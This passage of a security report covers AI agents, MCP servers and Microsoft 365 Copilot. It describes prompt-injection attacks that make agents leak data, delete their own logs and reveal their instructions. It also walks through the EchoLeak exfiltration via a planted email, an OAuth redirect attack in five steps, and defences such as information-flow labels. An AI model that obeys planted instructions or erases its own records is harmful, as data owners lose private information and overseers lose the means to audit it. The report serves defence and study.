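Pirch and colleagues tested the most-starred agent of each of four types: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first; Nanobot, which keeps its core under 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

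Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean copy before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the harmful action happened, so the result didn't depend on the agent's reply. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Five of the 16 attacks used a malicious skill, and the other 11 came from a person who already had permission to message the agent.

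| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks blocked | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Sandboxing was the most effective defence. IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw all stopped attackers from rewriting the agent's code, reading secrets from its settings in memory or taking credentials from the user's home folder. NemoClaw's network filter also blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses, which the other three allowed. Small mistakes still left gaps that let the researchers change IronClaw's configuration and extract the standing instructions NemoClaw gives its model.

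All four agents failed two of the tests. They let one user retrieve what another user had told them, and they sent messages to people outside the conversation on request. None of them keeps data from different tools or users in separate contexts.

OpenClaw scored zero with its optional sandbox off. The researchers left it off to test what a typical user would get. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but they switched it on because Nanobot's documentation recommends it. OpenClaw might have blocked some of the five sandbox attacks if its sandbox had been on too.

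The choice of model also mattered more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Their main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When they repeated the 16 OpenClaw attacks on other models without rewording them, 9 succeeded with Gemini-2.5-flash, 11 with Gemini-2.5-pro and 5 with GPT-5.5. On IronClaw the model made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 would have protected OpenClaw's users from most of these attacks as written, but a determined attacker could probably have reworded some of them to succeed. The researchers had no budget left to adapt the OpenClaw attacks, but on IronClaw a simple injected instruction overcame a refusal by one of the Gemini models.

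### The project's account and the changes since

Steinberger describes OpenClaw as a virtual assistant. In February 2026, the project's guide *Security* (2026) called it "both a product and an experiment". The documentation assumes one trusted operator for each gateway, and OpenClaw explicitly does not promise to protect mutually hostile users of a shared agent from each other.

Most of the 11 attacks through messages fall outside that promise, because the attacker was someone the owner had allowed to message the agent. This is a fair defence for a personal assistant on one person's laptop, but a weaker one for a company that connects the agent to a shared Slack workspace, where the project warns that any permitted sender can direct the agent's tools. A lone user isn't entirely safe either, since an attacker could make the same requests through a sentence planted in an email.

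Some of the security work came before the surge in users. Around 11 January, according to Clawdbot's changelog, the set-up process began to create an access token by default, even for local use. Later that month, the built-in security check began to flag a local control panel without authentication as critical, according to Clawdbot's *fix: tighten security audit for loopback auth*. The Biggish's *OpenClaw's 21,000 exposed instances reveal gap between AI agent hype* reports that the final renaming coincided with 34 security changes. One maintainer publicly warned that OpenClaw was too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line. The developer seems to have worked on security but released new functions to a fast-growing public before that work had caught up. Competition and user demand, discussed later, may help explain this order.

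Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project. OpenClaw's defaults are now stricter. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts only local connections and requires authentication. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway won't start on a wider network without authentication. If a token or password is set, it now rejects requests that come through an unlisted proxy on the same machine. On most messaging channels, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer.

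Several of the older choices remain. Container images still listen on all networks by default. OpenClaw's *Security* page presents this as deliberate and tells owners to combine it with authentication. The same page confirms that, by default, agents with the message tool can write to other conversations and messaging services, as all four agents did in the May study. Anyone who holds the gateway's shared token for web requests has the owner's full powers, and requesting narrower permissions has no effect. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation easier but still leaves the sandbox off unless the user enables it.

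### What an investigator could learn from the logs

OpenClaw keeps more evidence than many commercial agents show their customers. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* directs the owner to the gateway's log, the agent's session transcripts and any recent changes to the settings. The transcripts are the most useful, because they can contain file contents, commands and their output, and links. If a planted email led the agent to open a tax return and post it to a web address, an intact transcript could show the email, the file and the command in order.

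The gateway's log contains less detail. For traffic with connected programs, it records only errors and slow requests in normal mode, according to OpenClaw's logging guide, and the owner has to turn on verbose mode to see the rest. By default, OpenClaw saves the log in the computer's temporary folder, which many systems empty when they restart. It also removes recognised secrets from logs and transcripts, which limits the damage if someone steals those files but can make it harder to establish which key leaked.

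Identifying the intruder may be harder still. Someone who used a stolen token would have acted with the owner's authority. Before the January correction, the gateway treated a connection through a misconfigured proxy as coming from the owner's own machine. Since then, it has recorded no address for such connections. A transcript may also show that the agent started a skill's program but not what the program did by itself.

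OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that any user or program with access to the files can read the transcripts. The bigger weakness is that the agent can often alter its own records. In the May study, a person with permission to message the agent told it to delete the contents of its log, and this worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. Pirch and colleagues recommend storage that lets the agent add entries but not remove them. An owner can get much of this protection by continuously copying the logs to another machine.

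An employer may not have any of these records. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* warns that staff and suppliers try tools like OpenClaw without approval. If an employee installs OpenClaw on a personal laptop and connects it to a work mailbox, the transcripts stay on that laptop and the employer has only the mailbox's log. To find out where the contents of a message went after the agent opened it, the employer would need the employee to hand over the laptop before anyone deletes the files.

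## The Model Context Protocol: a connection standard with optional authentication

OpenClaw's gateway became much riskier once owners made it reachable from the internet. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has gone through a similar change on a larger scale. When Anthropic released it in November 2024, people mostly used it to connect an AI application to programs on the same computer. Companies now also use it to reach customer databases and cloud accounts over the internet. Its official software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to the maintainers' release post, Model Context Protocol (2026). Automated installations inflate such counts, but few agent developers can ignore the standard.

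### How a tool call travels

MCP connects a client to a server. The client is part of an AI application such as a coding assistant. The server is a separate program that offers tools, often for a single service such as a customer database.

In the invoice example, the client first requests the server's list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. When the model selects the customer lookup tool, the client sends the call to the server, which queries the database with whatever credentials it holds and returns the record.

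The exchange is much the same for local and remote servers, but different people can reach them. The client starts a local server as a program on the user's computer and exchanges text with it directly through a method called stdio. The local server can read its passwords or keys from the user's settings. A remote server runs on another machine and answers web requests. Anyone who can reach its address can send it a request, so it needs a way to check who is asking (authentication) and what they may do (authorization).

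### How the rules changed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) left authentication and authorisation out of its core and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. In *Authentication*, an early discussion on the project's GitHub pages, one participant called authentication "essentially a solved problem" for local servers, because the user can give the server its credentials. Someone who appears to be a maintainer replied that the team had thought about authentication, but not enough to put it in the specification. Another participant, who wanted to share a remote server with colleagues, found that the only immediate option was to put a separate proxy in front of it.

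The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added rules based on OAuth, a common standard that lets users give a program limited access to their account on another service without sharing their password. Three more revisions followed. The table combines the specifications with a timeline from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

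| Version | Authorization | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not in the core | Clients and servers may agree on their own method |
| March 2025 | Optional | OAuth rules for remote servers; automatic registration of clients recommended |
| June 2025 | Optional | Servers that use OAuth must check that each token was issued for them |
| November 2025 | Optional | A file published by the client becomes the preferred way to register |
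| July 2026 | Optional | Automatic registration deprecated; clients must check which login server answered, if it identifies itself |

Authorization is "OPTIONAL" in the June revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) from November and in the current *Authorization* (2026). Capitalised words like this have fixed meanings in technical standards. MUST is an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, and OPTIONAL leaves the choice to whoever builds the software. The strict rules therefore apply only to those who choose to support authorization. For example, a server that uses the OAuth rules must reject an expired token, but a server that never requires a token still complies.

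Optional authentication makes sense for a public weather service, but the specification also allows it for a server connected to a customer database. The project's guidance strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle emails, documents or databases, but a server without it can still comply with the specification. The specification's token rules are binding on servers that adopt them, so Mohiuddin goes too far in writing, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that the specification has no binding security requirements at all.

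### What researchers found on the internet

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, published the first large survey of authentication on remote MCP servers. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidates and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of these, 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found one mistake.

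Of the servers, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) required no credentials to use their tools, 2,312 relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

The researchers looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. They don't report how many they examined, so readers can't use this check to estimate how many open servers hold private records. At least one company exposed such records through a customer-management server that it had meant for internal use but left without authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses, without having to trick a model.

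The 40.55 per cent figure applies to servers that appear in these two databases. The databases can miss servers behind company firewalls, which may be better protected or may rely on the firewall alone.

### The registration flaw

Zhou and colleagues then examined the login process on 119 of the servers that used OAuth. They report 325 flaws, with at least one on each server, although their counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335.

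These 119 servers are not a random sample. Manual registration would have been too slow to test at scale, so the researchers started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets clients register automatically. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict enterprise access controls. The remaining servers all had the feature behind the most common flaw, and the researchers had probably excluded many of the better-defended ones.

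In an ordinary OAuth login, the user approves a program's request on the service's own page. The service then sends the user's browser to the program's return address with a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token. Traditionally, a developer registers the program and its return address in advance. Dynamic registration does this on the spot, and 114 of the 119 servers accepted any return address from an anonymous applicant. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

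1. The attacker registers a program with a return address on the attacker's own website and receives a valid client ID.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the service's real login page, with that client ID in it.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The service sends the one-time code to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the victim's account through the server.

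The victim has to click the link and approve the request, but the approval page is genuine, so checking its web address wouldn't help. The return address is a better clue, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show it on that page. OAuth's usual defence against stolen codes, a one-time secret known as PKCE, doesn't stop this version of the attack because it ties the code to whoever began the login, which here is the attacker.

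Zhou and colleagues stopped before taking over any real account. They reported the confirmed flaws to the vendors and received nine public vulnerability numbers, seven of them for this type of flaw. One affected server gave coding assistants access to a company's application error data.

The flaw is closely tied to the feature's purpose. In March 2025, the maintainers recommended dynamic registration because client programs can't know every server in advance and manual registration "would create friction for users". A server that accepts unknown programs must also accept return addresses it has never seen, unless it is set to allow only patterns considered safe. In the newer method, each program publishes a file at a web address it controls, and that address serves as the program's ID. An attacker can publish such a file too, but can't easily claim the address of a well-known application.

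Every MCP server studied had a flaw, but developers elsewhere also often make mistakes with OAuth, the login system that MCP adopted. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

### A second survey with a different method

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, tested how servers behave after a client connects. Padilla gathered addresses from 11 sources, including software registries and MCP directories. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla's software tested 414 of them, for instance by sending database commands or internal web addresses as inputs to their tools.

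| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers found | 7,973 | 640 |
| Tools open without credentials | 40.55% | 22.8% (106 of 464 in one scan) |
| No OAuth | 69.5% | 91.8% (380 of 414 tested) |
| Tested in depth | 119, for flaws in the login process | 414, mainly for flaws in the tools |
| Confirmed flaws | 325 | 68 |

Padilla's best-known figure, 91.8 per cent, is the share of servers without OAuth, some of which ask for a fixed token or key. Padilla's discussion section calls all of these servers "unauthenticated", which is wrong for the ones that ask for a token or key. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected the opening messages, which probably raised the percentage. Padilla found a smaller share of fully open servers than Zhou and colleagues did, but the two studies drew on different sources, so the difference doesn't show that security improved between them.

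The 68 flaws are stronger evidence than the percentages because Padilla checked them by hand. In a document-search server, a standard database attack string produced a much larger reply than a normal query, which indicated that the server was running the attacker's text as part of its query. Padilla also pointed another server's web-fetching tool at the internal address where Amazon's cloud machines get their credentials, and the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. This suggests that the server tried to reach the address, but the delay alone doesn't prove that an attacker could have read the credentials.

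Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring credentials. This count is less certain than the hand-checked flaws because it is based largely on the tools' names and descriptions. A tool called `run_command`, for example, might accept only a few harmless commands.

Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to experiments and temporary installations. A short-lived server gives attackers less time, but if it is faulty, its owner is also harder to find and warn.

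### What happens to the risk with ten servers

Both surveys examined servers one at a time, but a company may connect an agent to several. The security firm Pynt estimated that risk rises from 36 per cent with two MCP servers to 92 per cent with ten. The numbers are similar if each server independently carries a 20 per cent risk, which gives 36 per cent for two servers and 89 per cent for ten.

Suppose each server has a 20 per cent chance of an exploitable weakness. The chance that two servers are both sound is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the chance that at least one is weak is 36 per cent. For *n* servers, that chance is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

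| Servers | Chance that at least one is weak |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The result for two servers matches Pynt's figure, and the result for ten is three percentage points lower. No single rate per server reproduces both of Pynt's figures. A rate of about 22 per cent gives 92 per cent for ten servers, but 40 per cent for two.

The calculation assumes that a weakness in one server doesn't make a weakness in another more or less likely. This is doubtful when one team sets up all ten with the same software kit and habits. If the servers were either all sound or all weak, the risk would stay at 20 per cent however many the company added. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, so the calculation probably overstates the risk for ten servers.

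But the calculation also leaves out risks that arise only from combining servers. If one server reads public web pages and another sends email, an instruction planted on a web page could cause the agent to send a message, even if neither server has a flaw. Two servers make one pair and ten make 45, although most pairs wouldn't be dangerous. A server's tool descriptions can also contain planted instructions, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found this problem, called tool poisoning, in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 servers.

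A security team would therefore learn more from listing which servers bring in outside text and which can send data out than from counting servers. The 92 per cent figure is not the probability of an attack, which also requires an attacker who finds the exploitable weakness and something worth taking.

### Why the maintainers leave security to others

The maintainers' position is easiest to defend for local servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user's client started it as a program. The software kits don't try to protect the client and server from each other, and the policy says that stdio "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. The launch specification likewise said that users should consent before a tool runs, but that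 the protocol couldn't enforce this.

The security firm OX Security challenged this position in April 2026. A client starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file, so an attacker who can change the file can choose the command. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) describes such an attack on Windsurf, a coding tool. When a developer visited a malicious website, a hidden instruction on the page led the assistant to edit the configuration file, and Windsurf ran the new command without asking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, the problem affected the official kits in four programming languages and left as many as 200,000 servers at risk.

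Anthropic declined to change the protocol. Reports often add that the company considers checking inputs the developer's responsibility, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* traces that wording to OX and notes that Anthropic's only word on record was "expected". TechTalks reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, took the same view.

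OX had proposed four changes, including blocking high-risk commands by default and requiring developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode. Anthropic declined all four, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a critic who accuses the company of pushing the work onto others. The maintainers are right that a protocol can't make a program safe once the user has chosen to run it, but in the Windsurf attack the developer never made that choice. A safer default in the kits or an approval step in Windsurf could have helped.

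The maintainers' main stated reason for leaving authentication optional on remote servers is ease of connection. Adding security does take work. In their July 2026 release post, they report that authorization takes up most of the time implementers spend on integration. Padilla answers that optional protection fails when a developer can put a server online with one command. He compares MCP with Elasticsearch and Redis, two data-storage programs that once accepted network connections without a password by default. Padilla wants the software development kits to turn OAuth on for every remote server unless the developer switches it off. A public weather service could still switch it off, so the proposal would preserve most of the flexibility the maintainers want.

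A stricter specification alone might achieve less than protection switched on by default in the kit. The March 2025 revision already required every client to use PKCE, yet 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested accepted logins without it or with a weaker form. Many developers apparently built only enough of the login process to make connections work, so they would be more likely to have protection if they didn't need to add it themselves.

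The July 2026 revision tightens some OAuth rules. For instance, a client may no longer reuse credentials from one login server with another. But SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* argues that the revision also moves important security work from the protocol to developers and operators. The removal of sessions, which used to link a client's successive requests, is probably one example. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the model a reference to pass back, and the server's developer has to make sure nobody else can use that reference.

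### What clients and servers have to log

The specification recommends that clients log tool use for auditing, but it doesn't require clients or servers to keep a record of tool calls.

MCP did include a logging feature, which lets a server send messages about its work to the client. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), servers should remove sensitive information from these messages, and clients need not save them. Removing this information protects customers' details, but a message might then report a successful database query without showing whose record was returned. Since July 2026, a server must not send log messages unless the client opts in with its request.

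The same revision deprecated the feature. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) tells developers to write to the server's error output instead or to use OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does. The documentation for the protocol's official Python kit describes the feature as "not replaced". Developers can choose better tools, but the protocol no longer offers new software a built-in way to deliver a server's log to the company using that server.

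The kits may fill part of this gap. The Python kit traces every message by default, including how long each request took and whether it failed, according to its documentation. Somebody still has to collect and keep those traces, and timings don't show what data a tool returned. The July revision describes how a client can pass a trace identifier to a server, which could help an investigator link records across tools.

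Optional authentication makes these records less useful. A server without authentication can log that someone looked up customer 4471, but it may have only a network address to identify who asked. The client should send its name and version with each request, but these identify the software, not the person, and an attacker can fake them. The project's guidance lists auditing as one reason to use authorization.

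The agent's log may also omit what happens to data after it reaches the server. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that the specification's authorization rules do not cover requests that a server makes to other services. If the customer-lookup server sends a customer's record to an outside address-checking company, the agent's log would show only the original call and its result. To find out about the address check, the deployer would need the server operator's log, if the operator kept one. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from an industry coalition, lists insufficient logging and auditability as a separate class of threat.

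## EchoLeak: how one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. Security researchers disclosed it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider with no account could have obtained internal data by sending an employee an email. Authentication would not have stopped this, because Copilot was already working under the employee's logged-in account and reading only what that employee could read.

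### The path out of the mailbox

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mail and files and puts relevant passages into the context window. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public reports but did not run it themselves. The attacker sent the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked about something the email seemed relevant to, Copilot retrieved it alongside internal documents, and the model followed the instructions. The model's reply included a web image whose address contained confidential details. The employee's software tried to load the image as soon as the reply appeared, which sent those details to the attacker's server.

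The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the hidden instructions kept Copilot from naming the email as a source.

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a company that reviewed Copilot's tools would have found none that could write to outsiders. Displaying an ordinary answer sent the data out.

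### Three protections and their gaps

Microsoft had built at least three protections against this kind of attack. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it let the attacker's email through because the email read like a business request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it missed links written in one valid format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request, so the attacker could route the data through Teams.

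Only the classifier depended on interpreting text. The link filter and the approved list were fixed rules outside the model, and they failed because they didn't cover every route. EchoLeak therefore doesn't show that fixed rules are always safer than trained defences.

This kind of attack was already publicly known. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2024 attack in which a hidden prompt made Copilot find private data and put it into a link that the user had to click. In another attack that year, ChatGPT's Mac app sent out users' conversations in the address of an invisible image. Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote that similar leaks had appeared in a dozen products. He attributes them to a "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out.

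### Discovery and repair

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so Copilot customers, unlike OpenClaw's owners, had nothing to install. But those customers had been exposed for at least three months after the report, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* says the default settings left them open to the attack.

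SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral say more cautiously that there was no evidence of exploitation. Such evidence depends on good records, but some Copilot actions left no entry in the audit log, as the next section explains.

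### Why Copilot reads both together

In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the Aim Labs researchers say that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. But an employee who asks Copilot for help with a client's question wants it to combine the two, because the question is in an outside email and the answer is in an internal contract or price list. An assistant that kept them apart would be safer, but the employee would have to compare them by hand.

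Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts, and they accept that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Restricting images would inconvenience users less, because few people need an assistant's answer to load pictures from unknown websites. Reddy and Gujral expect that strict limits on image addresses would have stopped the automatic leak. They didn't test this, but if they are right, Microsoft could have prevented EchoLeak without giving up the combined search. A ban on outside images would not protect an agent whose job includes sending email, though.

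### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control is meant for that harder case. It tracks where text came from instead of looking for suspicious wording. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, software labels each piece of data that enters the agent, passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from it, and checks them before the agent acts. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

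Suppose Dana, an account manager, asks an agent to summarise a client's email together with a confidential contract draft. The email is untrusted, which is enough to make the summary untrusted, and only people allowed to read both sources may read the summary.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Client's email | Untrusted | Dana, the client |
| Contract draft | Trusted | Dana, the legal team |
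| Summary of both | Untrusted | Dana |

A typical rule allows the agent to send data only if it made the decision using trusted text alone or if every recipient is permitted to read the data. A summary addressed to an outsider fails both conditions, so the software blocks it even if the model detects nothing odd in the email.

This rule would have stopped EchoLeak only if the software had applied it to replies as well as tool calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that treats replies to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. The paper also explains how to check replies. In a later article, Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved websites as public channels. Even that check could have missed EchoLeak if the approved list had still included the Teams service.

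### When the client should get the summary

Even if the client's email is a genuine request for the summary and Dana wants to send it, the software blocks the message, because an honest request and a planted instruction have the same labels. It would also stop the agent from sending the summary to the legal team, since the client wrote only to Dana. If Dana had asked the agent to summarise the contract alone and send the summary to the client, the rule would have allowed it, because with no outside text in the context window, only Dana could have given the instruction.

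Dana could approve this one message, or the company could add the client to the contract's permitted readers. She could also endorse the email, which tells the software to treat it as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with ten tasks, where one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if Dana overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the software will treat that instruction as trusted too.

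Some designs partly avoid this drawback by using two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) explains that one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, while a second model reads that data but can't call tools. FIDES and CaMeL, both from 2025, combine this arrangement with labels. The planning model sees a placeholder instead of the email's text, but it can still tell a tool to forward the email or ask the second model to summarise it.

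This works when the plan doesn't depend on what the email says. But if the user asks the agent to add a meeting only when an email requests one, the planner needs to know whether the email does. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves very little room for a planted instruction. A request to do whatever the email asks is much harder to secure, because the email determines the plan.

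The protection also has limits by design. FIDES blocks direct flows of data, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the hidden data. Garby notes that information flow systems often relax their guarantees in this way to stay usable. An email could also make the second model write a false or empty summary, which the agent could then pass on without breaking any rule.

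### What CaMeL and FIDES cost

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Companies usually pay by the token, so this roughly triples the model bill for a task.

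Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with an older model, GPT-4o. By their corrected count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. A basic agent with label checks, and no second model or placeholders, also stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks in three of the four environments.

| Tasks completed, with no attack under way | Undefended agent | Label checks only | FIDES |
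|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the four environments weighted equally, the undefended agent completed 84 per cent of tasks and FIDES 50 per cent. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more than the basic agent in the middle column, which has to obey the same rules. This shows that FIDES is a better way to enforce labels, but a company that switched to it from an undefended agent would lose 34 points. During attacks the gap shrank to 22 points, because planted instructions also distracted the undefended agent from its tasks.

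Some of the loss was intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up the placeholders or opened data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES rose from 41 to 68 per cent on travel tasks, so part of the loss measured in 2025 was due to the models of the time.

### Counting approvals as well as tasks

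Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind FIDES, argue that these comparisons are unfair to the defences. The tests stop a defended agent whenever it breaks a rule, but let an undefended agent take any action as if somebody had approved it. Many real products ask the user before they change or send anything, so Kolluri's team measured how many tasks an agent could finish without asking for approval.

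By that measure, the defence helped. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without human approval. FIDES finished 50.1 per cent, and PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and rules, finished 59.1 per cent. With approvals allowed and the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks as FIDES (73.2 against 75.7 per cent) but needed fewer approvals across the whole benchmark (19.2 against 36.8).

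The effect of the defence therefore depends on what it replaces. If a company lets an agent act unsupervised, the agent would complete fewer tasks, but if staff approve every step, the defence would save them time. The comparison also depends on how carefully staff would have checked. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would catch every harmful action, but users of the coding agent mentioned earlier approved 93 per cent of its requests. People might check more carefully if they received fewer requests, but Kolluri's study didn't test real users.

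On a second benchmark, agents had to post a comment or vote for a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites where attackers had planted instructions. With all four models, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack, asked for no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. Hiding the planted text did not reduce task completion because the agent never had to read it to do its job.

### The cost of mixing, measured

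A November 2026 study, *FLOWSH*, comes closest to Copilot's situation. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command line for agents that tracks labels on files and web traffic. They tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as handling email, planning a week and finding related research, and ran each task three times. They made the worst-case assumption that once the model had read the attacker's text, the attacker controlled everything it wrote.

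With no protection and no approvals, the agent completed 94 per cent of the task runs, but all 51 attacks succeeded. With FLOWSH, none of 40 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 59 per cent of the runs. With FLOWSH and a simulated approver who never made a mistake, the agent completed 88 per cent and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. With the same approver but no label tracking, it completed 96 per cent but needed 6.7 approvals per completed task.

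FLOWSH's losses were all in one kind of task.

| Data the task required | Runs completed without approvals | Runs completed with a perfect approver |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted, some confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Some untrusted, all public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted, some confidential | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

The agent completed all 24 runs that didn't need both untrusted and confidential data. When a task needed both, it completed only 22 per cent without help. Dana's summary needs both, as do many of the questions that make Copilot useful. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, so the proportion that needed both is weak evidence of how common such tasks are in a typical office. Still, the results support the idea that combining untrusted and confidential data makes an assistant both useful and hard to secure.

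Programming was easier. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, FLOWSH completed 62 per cent of runs without approvals, compared with 78 per cent for the unprotected agent. The researchers labelled the task files and the usual sources of software packages as trusted and public, so the agent could often work without mixing risky data. Some failures were unrelated to the labels. For example, FLOWSH shuts down every program when a command ends, which broke tasks that needed a server to keep running.

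*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that these drawbacks are common. Of the 41 defences it surveys, 33 need extra computing, and 18 of those rely heavily on another language model. Most of the defences can't support tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds along the way.

### Train the model or restrict it

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, the way an operating system treats a program, and enforce security rules in separate software. That software checks each action before it happens, so its protection doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack. Engineers can examine the rules and tighten them without weakening earlier restrictions. The paper objects to relying on training the model as the only defence, not to training itself.

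There are also good reasons to train models to resist attacks. The paper acknowledges that outside controls take engineering work, slow agents down and make them less useful. A well-trained model might also tell Dana's genuine client from an impostor, which labels can't do, and it might refuse to write a false summary. In the OpenClaw tests described earlier, changing only the model stopped most of the attacks.

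However, attackers can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences that work through the model or its inputs. In the original tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Narisetty and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, during coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred.

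If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured figure is lower, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently. That is a benefit of training, but it isn't enough to protect a company that accepts email from anyone, because an attacker can send a hundred emails.

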